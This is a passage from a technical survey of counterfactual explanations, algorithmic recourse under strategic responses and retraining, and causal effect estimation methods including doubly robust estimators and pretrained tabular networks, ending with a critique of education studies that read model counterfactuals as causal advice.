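| Three causes | Counterfactual explanation | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.1 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.1 |
| Two causes, one effect | Counterfactual explanation | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.3 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.3 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
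| Covid infection | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

Improvement-focused recourse reached its target everywhere except with the subpopulation version in the Covid setting, where only 61% of people improved against a target of 75%. That version's averages include people who did not need advice, as in the budgeting example. The successes were to be expected, because the same equations were used to choose the actions and to determine their results.

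The paper concludes that similar models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice from counterfactual explanations. The table does not support this, because those models accepted at least 60% of the people who followed the advice, and all of them in the Covid setting. Even when a different model accepts the people who followed the advice, the advice may not have improved anyone's outcome.

Improvement-focused advice also doesn't help someone who wants to contest a decision. If the hospital's model uses a visitor's country of origin, an ordinary counterfactual explanation might show this, but improvement-focused advice never will, because country of origin does not cause infection.

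### Redesigning the model

One could object that the model is at fault and the hospital should stop using symptoms. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup reply that this would make the predictions less accurate. In their example, the share of wrong decisions would rise from 5% to 9%.

However, those figures describe visitors who have not yet reacted to the model. When a refused visitor hides her symptoms, the chance that the model's decision about her is right falls from 95% to 5%. Half of all visitors have symptoms, so if a share q of those with symptoms hide them, the symptom model's accuracy falls to 0.95 − 0.45q. Once q exceeds about 9%, a model that uses only vaccination makes fewer mistakes.

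Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, derive a general version of this trade-off for linear models. If people's changes are unrelated to their original features, the squared error after they respond is the sum of a constant, the model's error on the original population, and its error in predicting how people's changes affect their outcomes. Ordinary training reduces only the error on the original population.

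Removing the effects of the outcome from a model is not always the right remedy. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives an example in which a model uses only an effect and still encourages improvement. Let X be practice at programming, Y skill and Z contributions to open-source software, where X raises Y and Y raises Z. An employer rewards only Z. Suppose that raising Z by 1 takes an applicant 0.625 units of effort, but raising X by 0.5 as well brings the total down to 0.5, because practice makes contributing easier. She will do both, and her skill will rise by 0.5. The distance measure of Wachter and colleagues adds up the changes separately and does not account for this, so a generator that used it would recommend raising only Z.

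Rewarding a real cause can also make the outcome worse. Shavit and colleagues imagine a car insurer that cannot observe how carefully people drive. Having a motorcycle licence reduces accident costs by 1 unit, because riders understand other riders, but learning to ride makes people more reckless, which adds 2 units. Owning a car has no effect on accident costs by itself, but people who buy a new one drive more carefully to protect it, which saves 2 units. To reduce accident costs, the insurer should reward car ownership rather than the licence, even though only the licence is a cause.

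A designer therefore needs to know what people will do in response to a model and what those actions will cause. Miller and colleagues prove that this causal knowledge is unavoidable. Suppose an analyst knows which variables have a direct causal link, but not the direction of each link. For a link between A and B, she can treat B as the outcome, make A the only thing people can change, and look for a decision rule that improves B. If such a rule exists, A causes B. If not, B causes A, because the proof assumes that a suitable change to a cause can always raise the average of its effect. A method that could always find such rules would therefore also reveal the direction of every link, which analysts often cannot determine from observational data.

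Experiments can supply the missing information. Shavit and colleagues have the decision-maker publish one rule that ignores every feature and others that each reward a single feature. The rise in the average outcome under each single-feature rule shows how much to reward that feature. With d features this takes d + 1 rules, which can run at the same time on different groups. The decision-maker does not need to know the causal graph or even how many features are hidden, but has to accept worse predictions during the experiment and wait for the outcomes, which is more practical for short loans than for careers. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) adds that such work covers only linear regression and relies on assumptions that make causal discovery possible.

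### When many people follow the same advice

Suppose many of the hospital's visitors take cough drops, and the hospital retrains its model on 2,000 records from before the advice and 2,000 from after it. The new score is

4.1V + 3.3S − 4.8

An unvaccinated visitor without symptoms now scores −1.5, so the hospital refuses her. The advice now works only for vaccinated visitors, who made up just 13% of those the first model refused. The change also harms unvaccinated visitors who never had symptoms. The first model admitted them, and 65% of them don't have Covid, but the hospital can no longer tell them apart from people who have taken cough drops.

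Predictions are "performative" when they change the data they are about. König and colleagues (2025) call a recourse method performatively valid if retraining never turns an acceptance into a refusal. This means the best model for the new data must accept every set of features that the old one accepted, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that if there are no hidden confounders, advice can fail this test only if it changes an effect of the outcome or depends on one.

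Changing an effect of the outcome can change the prediction without changing the outcome. Let Y = C + noise and E = Y + noise, where both noise terms are normal with variance 1 and a favourable outcome is a Y of at least 0. The best model accepts people when C + E is at least 0. Someone with C = −1 learns that she needs an E of 1, which puts her on the threshold with a predicted chance of 50%. But once she has set E herself, it carries no information about Y. If the noise in her Y is drawn afresh before she reapplies, her real chance is 16%, the same as for anyone with C = −1. Any mixture of 50% and 16% is below 50%, so the retrained model rejects people with these features, even if only a few of them followed the advice. Nearest counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to this because they stop at the threshold.

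Advice that changes only a cause can also fail. In another of their examples, ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people are qualified if their ability is above 0.55, or above 0.45 if they have a degree. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified. An employer invites anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It therefore invites all graduates, 55% of whom are qualified, and refuses only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

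The refused applicants all have an ability of 0.55 or less. If they get degrees, only the 18% with an ability above 0.45 become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the graduates in the data, the share of qualified graduates drops to 48%, and the retrained model refuses every graduate, including those who never got advice. The advice changed a real cause, but it went only to people selected for having no GitHub activity, and their new records no longer show this.

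The individual version of improvement-focused recourse would not have recommended the degree, because an 18% chance of improvement is too low. The subpopulation version would have recommended it with a target of 50%, because that version applies the 55% average to everyone.

König and colleagues show that advice to change only causes is safe if the noise in the outcome and its effects is redrawn before people reapply. It is also safe if the noise stays the same and people's new records are as informative about it as their old ones were, as in linear models. The GitHub example meets neither condition.

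In simulations where effects were easier to change than causes, causal recourse did little better than counterfactual explanations, even though it used the true equations. With the individual version of causal recourse, acceptance rates fell by 16 to 98 percentage points after retraining, and by 81 points in the model fitted to college grades. Knowing how features affect each other does not prevent gaming if the goal is still to change the prediction.

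### Retraining until the model settles

A lender could also anticipate these responses when it trains its model. Avasarala and colleagues proposed a framework for this in July 2026. The lender uses a linear score with weights w, and recommends the action a that maximises the person's new score minus cost(a)/κ. The number κ measures how easily people can act. If costs are quadratic, with cost matrix C, the best action is

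a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

where G contains the total effect of each direct change on every feature, including effects through other features. The action doesn't depend on the person's own features, so everyone gets the same advice. It also maximises the predicted score and not the real outcome, so the lender can discourage gaming only by choosing different weights.

A case with one feature shows what retraining does. Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1 and predicts y with a slope of 1, but does not affect y. If a change of a costs a², everyone raises x by κw/2, and the best weight for the new data is

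1 / (1 + κ²w²/4)

With κ = 2, repeated retraining settles at a weight of 0.68, but with κ = 6 it ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is high, people game the feature, so its weight in the next model is low. People then stop gaming it, and its weight rises again. If raising x by 1 raised y by 1, the weight would stay at 1 throughout.

This result holds only if the score has no constant term. Since everyone changes by the same amount, a constant could offset the shift. The weight on x would then return to 1, and people would have as much reason to game the score as before.

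A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. It need not be the best possible model, but finding the best one is hard because the loss can have several low points. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if

κ < μ / (βΛ)

Here μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, β limits how fast the loss's slope can change, and Λ is larger when actions are easy to take and causal effects are strong. Under this condition, the distance between the stable model and the best one is at most proportional to κΛ/μ.

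They tested the framework on simulated loans with seven features and on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The theorem guaranteed convergence only for κ up to about 10⁻⁸, a level at which people barely respond. But in the experiments, repeated retraining converged for every κ they tried on the Taiwanese data, though not when κ was 5, 10 or 15 on the simulated loans. Stable models were better than an ordinary model at predicting people's outcomes after they had acted, and this advantage grew with κ.

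Avasarala and colleagues conclude that their models reduce the incentive to game. The experiments support this only indirectly, because they do not measure how much of each rise in the score comes from a better outcome. In the Taiwanese data, the "real" outcome is itself predicted by a logistic regression fitted to the same features, and the effects of people's actions on it are also estimated by regression. These data cannot show whether following the advice would have made any customer more likely to pay her bills.

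## Methods that estimate causal effects from the same tables

To find out whether an action makes people more likely to repay, a bank has to estimate the action's effect on real repayments. Causal inference methods can do this using the same kind of table as a predictive model, with a row for each person and a recorded outcome. The counterfactuals they generate are outcomes, such as whether a person would have repaid if the bank had acted differently.

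### Switching the treatment column

The simplest method needs only one predictive model. The analyst picks one column as the treatment, T, and trains a model f to predict the outcome from T and the other columns, X. She sets T to 1 in every row and averages the predictions, then does the same with T set to 0. The difference is the estimated average effect:

(1/n) Σ [f(1, Xᵢ) − f(0, Xᵢ)]

This is the calculation behind a partial dependence plot, done at two points. Machine learning researchers call f an S-learner, for "single".

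A single model can miss an effect entirely, as when a decision tree never splits on T and so makes the same prediction for both values. In *Risk estimation using probability machines* (2014), Dasgupta, Szymczak and colleagues instead train two random forests, one on people with T = 1 and one on those with T = 0. They call the pair a "counterfactual machine". Each person gets a prediction from both forests, and the forest trained on the other group estimates how a "doppelganger" with the other treatment would have fared.

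A test of this method used 1,000 simulated datasets with ten yes-or-no features, three of which affected the outcome. The estimated effects centred on the true values and were almost as precise as those from a correctly specified logistic regression. With 100 features, the estimates shrank towards zero, probably because some forests had too few rows to learn from. The ten features were independent, so there was no confounding. The test therefore shows that forests can measure the strength of an association, but not that they can establish whether it is causal.

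A generator such as DiCE could also switch T and compare the predictions. The switched-treatment estimate differs in how the analyst sets it up. She chooses the treatment before seeing any predictions, and adjusts for confounders but not for consequences of the treatment. She then reports an average over many people, along with its statistical uncertainty.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 mild and 100 severe cases of a disease, and doctors gave a treatment mostly to the severe ones.

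| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

The treated patients did worse overall, but in each group the treatment added 10 percentage points.

Suppose the hospital's software labels patients "likely to recover" if their predicted chance of recovery is at least 60%. A model that uses only the treatment column predicts a 58% chance for treated patients, so their counterfactual explanation is "without the treatment, you would have been labelled likely to recover". This is true of the model, but stopping the treatment would lower their chance of recovery.

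If the model also uses severity, it predicts 50% for a treated patient with a severe case. Removing the treatment lowers the prediction to 40%, so the generator has to change her case to a mild one. That explanation is also true, but she cannot choose to have a mild case.

The switched-treatment method uses the model that includes severity to estimate an effect the hospital can act on. The average prediction would be (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70% if everyone had the treatment and (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60% if nobody had it, so the estimated effect is 10 percentage points.

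Its standard error is about 7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 24. Two hundred patients are therefore too few to rule out that the treatment does nothing. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the bias that would arise if doctors also favoured the frailer patients within each group.

### Weighting by the chance of treatment

A second method does not predict outcomes at all. It models who gets the treatment. The chance of treatment given a person's features, e(X), is her propensity score. Here it is 20% for mild cases and 80% for severe ones. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, give the formula for the average effect as

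E[ T × Y / e(X) − (1 − T) × Y / (1 − e(X)) ]

Only one in five mild cases had the treatment, so each treated mild patient stands for five mild patients and gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Four in five severe cases had it, so each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 58 treated patients who recovered then count as 18 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 140 out of 200, or 70%. For untreated patients the two weights are swapped, so the 72 who recovered count as 64 × 1.25 + 8 × 5 = 120 out of 200, or 60%, and the difference is again 10 points.

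Large weights make the result less certain, because a few people represent many. The 20 untreated severe patients are a tenth of the sample but account for more than half of the estimate's variance. If doctors had treated every severe case, overlap would fail for that group, since 1 − e(X) would be zero and the formula would require dividing by it.

### Two models, one of which may be wrong

Switching the treatment fails if the outcome model is wrong, and weighting fails if the propensity model is wrong. A doubly robust estimator combines them so that either model can be wrong, as long as the other is right. If m₁(X) and m₀(X) are the predicted outcomes with and without the treatment, the best-known version is

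(1/n) Σ [ m₁(Xᵢ) − m₀(Xᵢ) + Tᵢ(Yᵢ − m₁(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Tᵢ)(Yᵢ − m₀(Xᵢ)) / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) ]

The first two terms are the switched-treatment estimate. The other two correct it using the outcome model's errors on real patients, weighted by the chance of treatment. The hospital's records give these results:

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uses severity | Uses severity | +10 points |
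| Ignores severity | Uses severity | +10 points |
| Uses severity | Ignores severity | +10 points |
| Ignores severity | Ignores severity | −14 points |

In the second row, the outcome model predicts 58% for everyone with the treatment and 72% for everyone without it, so the estimate starts at −14 points. After weighting, treated patients recover 12 points more often than predicted and untreated patients 12 points less often, so the corrections add 24 points and bring the estimate to +10. In the third row, the propensity model wrongly gives everyone a 50% chance of treatment, but the outcome model's errors average zero within each group, so the wrong weights don't affect the estimate.

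More generally, the bias in the estimated average outcome under treatment is the average of

(true m₁ − m₁) × (true e − e) / e

If the outcome predictions are off by 10 points and the propensity scores by a tenth of their value, this bias is at most the product of the two errors, or 1 point. The errors of machine learning models often shrink slowly as the data grow, but the product of two such errors can shrink fast enough for the usual confidence intervals to be valid.

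A flexible model can also memorise who had the treatment. It then gives those people a propensity close to 1, so they all get a weight close to 1 and no longer represent the people without the treatment. Cross-fitting prevents this by splitting the data and making each person's predictions with models trained on other people.

Weckstein and colleagues tested doubly robust estimators on simulated data with four confounders. In a simple setting, where ordinary regressions were correct by design, the estimates with cross-fitting had an average bias of 0.3%, and 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. In a harder setting, the analyst had only nonlinear transformations of the confounders, so the treatment and outcome regressions were both wrong and double robustness gave no protection. Even with 5,000 rows, the estimates based on them had a bias of nearly 30%.

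Networks pretrained on millions of simulated tables, such as TabPFN, gave the best results in the harder setting. Their average bias was below 10%, and about 90% of their intervals contained the true effect. The best conventional method, a combination of ten flexible models, had a bias of 15%, and only 66% of its intervals contained the effect. Without cross-fitting, close to 95% of TabPFN's intervals still contained the effect in some settings, but only 66% did in the simple setting with 200 rows, apparently because TabPFN memorised who had the treatment. Weckstein and colleagues built unconfoundedness and overlap into every simulation, so these results show only how well the methods work when the causal assumptions are true.

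### Networks trained on simulated effects

TabPFN takes a whole table as input, including rows with missing outcomes, and predicts those outcomes in one pass without changing its weights. In the study above, it supplied predictions to an estimator. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes networks of the same type that estimate the causal effect directly. Developers can train these networks on true effects because the training tables come from simulations, which can calculate the outcomes under both treatments.

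Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, repeat these steps many times:

1. Draw a random process that generates features, treatments and outcomes.
2. Simulate a table of ordinary records from it.
3. Pick a person's features x and a treatment t, and calculate the true average outcome μₜ(x) for people with those features under that treatment.
4. Give the network the table, x and t, and have it output a probability distribution for μₜ(x).
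5. Adjust the network's weights to raise the probability of the true value.

The loss is the average of −log q(μₜ(x) | x, t, table), where q is the distribution the network outputs. After training, the network can estimate each person's outcome with and without the treatment from a real table. Its predicted distributions also show how uncertain these estimates are. Across 310 tasks from three standard benchmarks, CausalPFN had the best average rank for estimating how effects vary between people, and it was much faster than methods that need fitting to each dataset.

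The causal assumptions are built into the simulated training tables. Balazadeh and colleagues take columns from real or synthetic tables as features, and use a random function of those features alone to set each person's chance of treatment, so unconfoundedness holds in every training table. They prove that with enough data the ideal network finds the true effect if and only if effects are identifiable throughout the training simulations. This guarantee applies only to real tables where unconfoundedness also holds.

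If the hospital deleted the severity column, an ideal network of this kind would treat the remaining records as unconfounded and estimate an effect near −14 points, although the true effect is +10. With 20,000 patients in the same proportions, its uncertainty would be only about 1 point in either direction, and more data would narrow that range without correcting the estimate.

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader range of simulations, some with hidden confounders. Each simulation draws a random structural causal model, generates a table of ordinary records from it, then generates new people whose treatment is set by an intervention. The network learns to predict the new people's outcomes from the ordinary records. For the hospital's table without severity, its estimate of the average effect should remain uncertain however many patients there are, because without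 further assumptions those records are compatible with any average effect from −57 to +43 points. The probabilities the network assigns to values within that range depend on how often similar cases occurred in its training.

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six types of causal graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each. It predicted outcomes under intervention more accurately than a second network trained on the same simulations to predict outcomes without intervention, so the advantage comes from the training task. Do-PFN was also about as accurate as methods that had the correct graph. When a hidden confounder made the effect non-identifiable, its predictions were suitably uncertain. However, the test data came from the same kinds of equations as the training data, and Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that performance on real data depends on how well the simulations match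 reality.

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares these networks in several causal settings. In the back-door setting, the measured features block all confounding. In the front-door setting, a confounder is hidden, but the effect is still identifiable because the treatment acts only through a measured mediator. CausalFM, from *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), is a family of networks trained separately for different settings. Lower scores are better.

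| Method | Back-door | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| CausalFM | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| TabPFN in a doubly robust estimator | 0.143 | not tested |
| Neural network with the front-door formula | not tested | 0.227 |

CausalPFN does better than Do-PFN when CausalPFN's assumption holds and worse when that assumption fails. In both settings, the best method uses a formula that the analyst chose to suit the causal structure. *Causal Foundation Models* reports that networks with causal training outperform ordinary tabular networks, but here a recent version of TabPFN did better than all three causally trained networks in the back-door setting.

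### Predicting one person's other outcome

CausalPFN and Do-PFN predict outcomes for people with given features. They do not use a particular person's actual outcome, which Pearl's method needs to infer her noise. *CAFE*, from September 2026, trains a network for the harder task of predicting what that person's outcome would have been under a different treatment. Each training example simulates a person twice with the same noise, once with her original treatment and once with a different one. The network receives a table of other people, the person's full record (including her original outcome) and the new treatment value, and learns to predict her second outcome. The causal models used in these simulations have between 3 and 64 variables, additive noise and no hidden variables.

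The main test uses seven datasets from C-Suite, a collection of simulated causal problems. The table gives the typical error in a person's predicted outcome (the root mean squared error). The "no change" column gives the error from predicting that the person's outcome stays the same.

| Dataset | No change | Best of seven other methods | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear collider | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
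| Linear fork | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Nonlinear fork | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Large back-door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Nonlinear Simpson | 1.36 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Product Simpson | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Weak arrows | 1.07 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

CAFE had the lowest error on six of the seven datasets. The exception was the nonlinear fork, where the treatment has no effect and a method named FiP made no error. FiP's error also equals the "no change" figure on the large back-door and weak arrows datasets, so it probably predicted no effect on all three, which was correct only for the fork. CAFE's errors were still large on the two Simpson datasets, although the answers are identifiable. None of the methods was given the true graph, and all seven datasets satisfy the assumptions built into CAFE's training.

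A switched-treatment model can also make individual predictions if the analyst adds the estimated effect to the person's actual outcome:

y + f(t, x) − f(t₀, x)

Here t₀ is the treatment she had. With additive noise, this gives the exact answer if f is exact, all other variables are measured, none of them is a consequence of the treatment, and the outcome does not directly affect the treatment. On a version of the linear collider that met these conditions, a switched TabPFN model had an error of 0.04, and CAFE had an error of 0.03. On another version, whose features included a common effect of the treatment and the outcome, the TabPFN model's error was 0.71 and CAFE's was 0.06.

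This advantage depends on which graphs are simulated for training. Retraining CAFE on only back-door graphs raised its error from 0.06 to 0.39 on that second version, and from 0.00 to 1.20 on a linear fork where the outcome affected the treatment. The architecture and training task stayed the same, so the change in simulated graphs caused the loss of accuracy.

The training simulations also determine CAFE's answer when the data cannot identify the graph. In one test, the treatment, a feature and the outcome all have correlations of 1/2 with each other, and six causal orderings fit equally well. Raising the treatment by 1 leaves the outcome unchanged in three orderings, raises it by 1/2 in two and raises it by 1/3 in one. If all six are equally likely in advance, the correct probabilities of these effects are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, respectively. CAFE's predictions came close to these probabilities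 with 1,000 rows. But the probabilities depend on the assumption that the orderings are equally likely, and adding more rows would not show which ordering is true.

### An effect for every column

Users of explainable AI often want to know which features matter, without naming one treatment. Flaxman and colleagues train FADO to estimate the effect of every feature at once. For each feature it targets

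E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

where the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the result is in standard deviations of Y. The training data come from 11 families of simulated causal models, some with hidden confounders.

On new simulated models, the correlation between FADO's estimates and the true effects was 0.98 for linear models with non-Gaussian noise, 0.83 with hidden confounders and 0.79 with Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise can make it impossible to identify the direction of the causal arrows. SHAP scores had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Double machine learning, which needs a separate set of confounders for each treatment, did no better than SHAP when each feature was used as the treatment in turn.

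FADO can still report a consequence of the outcome as a cause of it. Flaxman and colleagues took data from a randomised trial of marketing e-mails and added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome. FADO estimated the effect of this column at +1.03 and the effect of the e-mail at −0.01. A marketer who relied on these estimates would have dropped the e-mail and tried to change the added column.

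They also compared FADO and CausalPFN on 124 real randomised trials. The correlation between the estimates and the trials' results was 0.85 for FADO and 0.96 for CausalPFN. But a randomised trial's result is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, which anyone who knows which column records the treatment can calculate from the same table. The comparison shows that the networks can approximate this calculation on real data, but it doesn't show that they can correct for confounding.

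### Training on both outcomes of the same person

Most of these networks learn from one potential outcome per simulated person. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, train them on both together. The benefit is clearest for the spread of individual effects among people with the same features, whose variance is

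σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcomes with and without the treatment, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose a treatment shortens every patient's hospital stay by exactly two days, and stays have a standard deviation of three days. Then ρ is 1 and the effects have no spread. A network that treats the two outcomes as independent sets ρ to 0 and gives the effects a standard deviation of 4.2 days, as if the treatment lengthened many patients' stays.

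Danisman and colleagues retrained three networks in this way. On five benchmark datasets, Do-PFN's average relative error in estimating average effects fell from 0.89 to 0.31. CausalPFN did not improve on average, and on one dataset its error in estimating how effects vary rose from 0.82 to 1.20. It has less to gain from the retraining because it is usually trained to predict the expected outcome, without noise. Predicting two outcomes at once also takes more computation, so Danisman and colleagues had the new versions predict outcomes on a much coarser scale.

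Real data, even from a randomised trial, cannot determine the correlation ρ. The shift and flip models of the budgeting course produce the same records, but ρ is 1 in the shift model and −1 in the flip model. The retrained networks therefore take ρ from the training simulations that fit the table. Danisman and colleagues could calculate ρ in the simulated tests on Do-PFN's six types of graph, and it was close to 1. The improved intervals in those tests show that a network can learn the correlation typical of such simulations, but they do not show that real patients have the same correlation.

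Their test on real outcomes uses pairs of twins, treating one twin's outcome as the other's counterfactual. Joint training reduced squared error by 22% to 48% compared with networks whose ρ was guessed at random within the range the data allowed. But the correlation between twins' outcomes need not match the correlation between one person's outcomes under two treatments.

### Synthetic tables that preserve the effect

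Hospitals and banks often cannot share their records, so they may release a synthetic table with similar statistics. In *Beyond Distributional Fidelity*, Tao, He and colleagues (2026) prove that a synthetic table can be almost indistinguishable from the original and still have a very different treatment effect. This can happen when the treatment is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients had a treatment, and half of both the treated and untreated patients recovered. The estimated effect is zero. If a synthetic table changes 30 of the treated patients from "not recovered" to "recovered", the estimated effect becomes 30 percentage points. Only 0.3% of the rows are different, and the overall recovery rate rises from 50% to 50.3%.

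Tao and colleagues trained three popular programs for making synthetic tables on the same data and used CausalPFN to estimate the average effect in 100 tables from each. CTGAN distorted the effect badly and TVAE less so. TabDDPM, a diffusion model, came closest, but its estimates were still consistently shifted.

To correct this, they add a penalty to TabDDPM's training:

loss = usual loss + λ × causal discrepancy

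The causal discrepancy is the distance between two distributions that CausalPFN predicts for the effect, one from the real table and one from a synthetic table. Ordinary training cannot reduce it directly, because it can be measured only after the program has generated a whole table. Tao and colleagues therefore generate several tables at a time, measure the discrepancy of each, and adjust the program to make tables with large discrepancies less likely. They report that this preserves the effect better while keeping the tables realistic. Other approaches generate the features first and model the treatment and outcome separately.

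The penalty preserves an estimated effect, which may differ from the true one. If the hospital's table does not record severity, CausalPFN will estimate an effect near −14 points, and the penalty will train the program to reproduce that figure. The treatment will then appear harmful to researchers who analyse the synthetic table, just as it does in the original.

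## How counterfactual explanations come to be read as causal findings

Researchers who want to help struggling students could use the methods just described to estimate the effects of tutoring or extra quizzes. In several recent studies, researchers instead train a model to predict who will fail, use a counterfactual generator to find changed inputs for which the model predicts a pass, and present those changes as advice. A single verb, such as "recover", can turn a claim about what the model predicts into a claim about what would happen to students.

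### Recovering students who have already failed

Three of these studies use the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset. It covers 32,593 students on 22 distance-learning courses in 2013 and 2014, and includes counts of their clicks on each kind of online material.

*Group Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studies one of these courses, which had 2,296 students, of whom 676 failed. The model uses ten totals, such as a student's clicks on forums or glossaries over the whole course, to predict whether the student passes. The researchers sort the failing students into three groups by how active they were. For each group, they look for a single set of new click totals that makes the model predict a pass for nearly everyone. The largest group is 499 students who clicked very little. In the example from this group, clicks on resources rise from 3 to 281, on collaboration tools from 2 to 27,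 and on external quizzes from 2 to 13.

The abstract says this approach can "recover 99.3% of students at risk of failing". Here, "recover" means only that the search found changes to a student's record that raised her predicted chance of passing above 80%. The researchers replaced numbers in the records of students who had already failed, then ran the model again. The courses had ended about a decade earlier, and nobody contacted the students. The three groups scored 100%, 100% and 98%, and the 99.3% seems to be the plain average of these, which counts a group of 12 students as much as the group of 499. DiCE, which generated a separate explanation for each student, scored 100% on the same measure.

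The formula also leaves out what the model predicted before the change. When tested on 202 failing students, the model wrongly predicted that 53 would pass. Some students like these may have counted as recovered without needing any change.

In the data, students with certain click patterns passed more often. One possible reason is that motivated students both click more and learn more. Another is that clicks are counted until the end of the course, so a low total may be a result of doing badly, like the credit score recorded after the loan. For example, a student who does badly on an early assignment may lose heart and stop logging in.

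The generator recommended less activity for the 12 students who had been very active but still failed. The paper calls this paradoxical, attributes it to the group's small size, and suggests adding a rule to prevent such advice. The group is too small, but the advice to click more comes from the same model and the same kind of evidence, and it seems sounder mainly because it agrees with what teachers already believe about studying.

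The paper's background section mixes the two meanings of "counterfactual". It lists propensity score matching, instrumental variables and two other techniques as methods for generating counterfactual explanations, then names DiCE as the most popular. The first four estimate treatment effects, so a reader who takes DiCE for a member of that family will expect it to find causes. Elsewhere the paper is more careful, describing the explanations as something that could "potentially and theoretically" save students and leaving it to educators to turn them into effective actions.

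Cavus and Kuzilek (2024), in *The Actionable Explanations for Student Success Prediction Models*, state in their abstract that the features must be "actionable and causal". Their example is a student who can pass the course by clicking more in the discussion forum before the exam. Their experiment compares four generators on 12 students whom a model predicted would fail. The five quality measures include how many features change and how realistic the result is, but none tests whether a feature is causal. Whether the changes are actionable is also in doubt. The study lists eight of the 14 features as impossible to change, but one generator changed 8.7 features on average, so it must have altered some of those eight.

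### Correcting an answer and learning the subject

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) make a stronger claim in *KTCF*, where they describe counterfactual explanations as "inherently causal and local". Their work is on knowledge tracing, which predicts from a student's past answers whether she will get the next question right. They generate explanations of these predictions and convert them into study instructions.

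In their example, a student got three of six arithmetic questions wrong. The model gives her a 34% chance of answering 3.2 ÷ 0.8 correctly. The generator finds that the prediction would change to "correct" if she had answered two of the earlier questions correctly, 0.19 × 0.14 and 3.5 ÷ 0.5. The software then recommends reviewing decimal multiplication, followed by decimal division.

The explanation changes two recorded answers, but the instruction is for the student to learn two topics. An answer is a sign of what a student knows. If a friend had whispered the two answers to her, her record would match the counterfactual exactly, and she would still be unable to divide decimals. Reviewing division before a question on division is sensible advice, but that follows from what teachers know about arithmetic, not from the counterfactual. Kim and colleagues supply some of this knowledge with a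 map of related topics, which makes the generator less likely to change answers on distant ones. The map has no arrows, so it does not show which topics prepare a student for others.

Kim and colleagues compared their method with DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues on an existing set of student records. Their best version flipped the prediction in 93% of cases and, unlike the other two methods, never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. It changed about 50 answers per student, a quarter of the student's history. These are good results for a counterfactual generator, but they offer little support for the paper's suggestion that the method might help solve the "2 sigma problem". The name comes from the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations above those in ordinary classes. Bloom measured what students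 had learned, whereas this method flips predictions by changing recorded answers, which requires no learning.

### Plans that a computer can check

Le, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R*, avoid several of these problems. Their model predicts whether a student will pass her next assessment, using only data the university had 14 or 7 days beforehand, so later events cannot leak into the features and the result cannot have caused the clicks. The generator selects from a short list of actions, such as reviewing quizzes or attending a support session. A second program checks that each plan fits into the remaining days, stays within a limit on effort and does not change fixed characteristics.

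The system produced 127,972 plans, all of which changed the prediction and passed the checks. When the researchers added a rule that the materials must be available at the right time, an eighth of a sample of 200 plans failed, which shows that the checks can detect plans nobody could follow.

Le and colleagues state that their evaluation does not establish that following a plan would improve a student's results. The average plan contains about one action and raises the predicted chance of passing by 38 percentage points. If this were a causal effect, one extra study activity in the last two weeks would enable more than a third of the students who try it to pass when they would otherwise have failed. More likely, students who do such activities differ in many other ways from those who don't. The plans also scored only 0.23 out of 1 for stability when the researchers retrained the model, but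 a real effect of revising for a test would not depend on which version of the model a university used.

Even this careful paper uses "post-intervention state" to mean the original row of data with a few numbers increased. In causal inference, the term would also cover everything else the intervention had affected.

### Adding a causal analysis

Two other studies accept that explanations of a predictive model are not enough and try to supply the missing causal knowledge.

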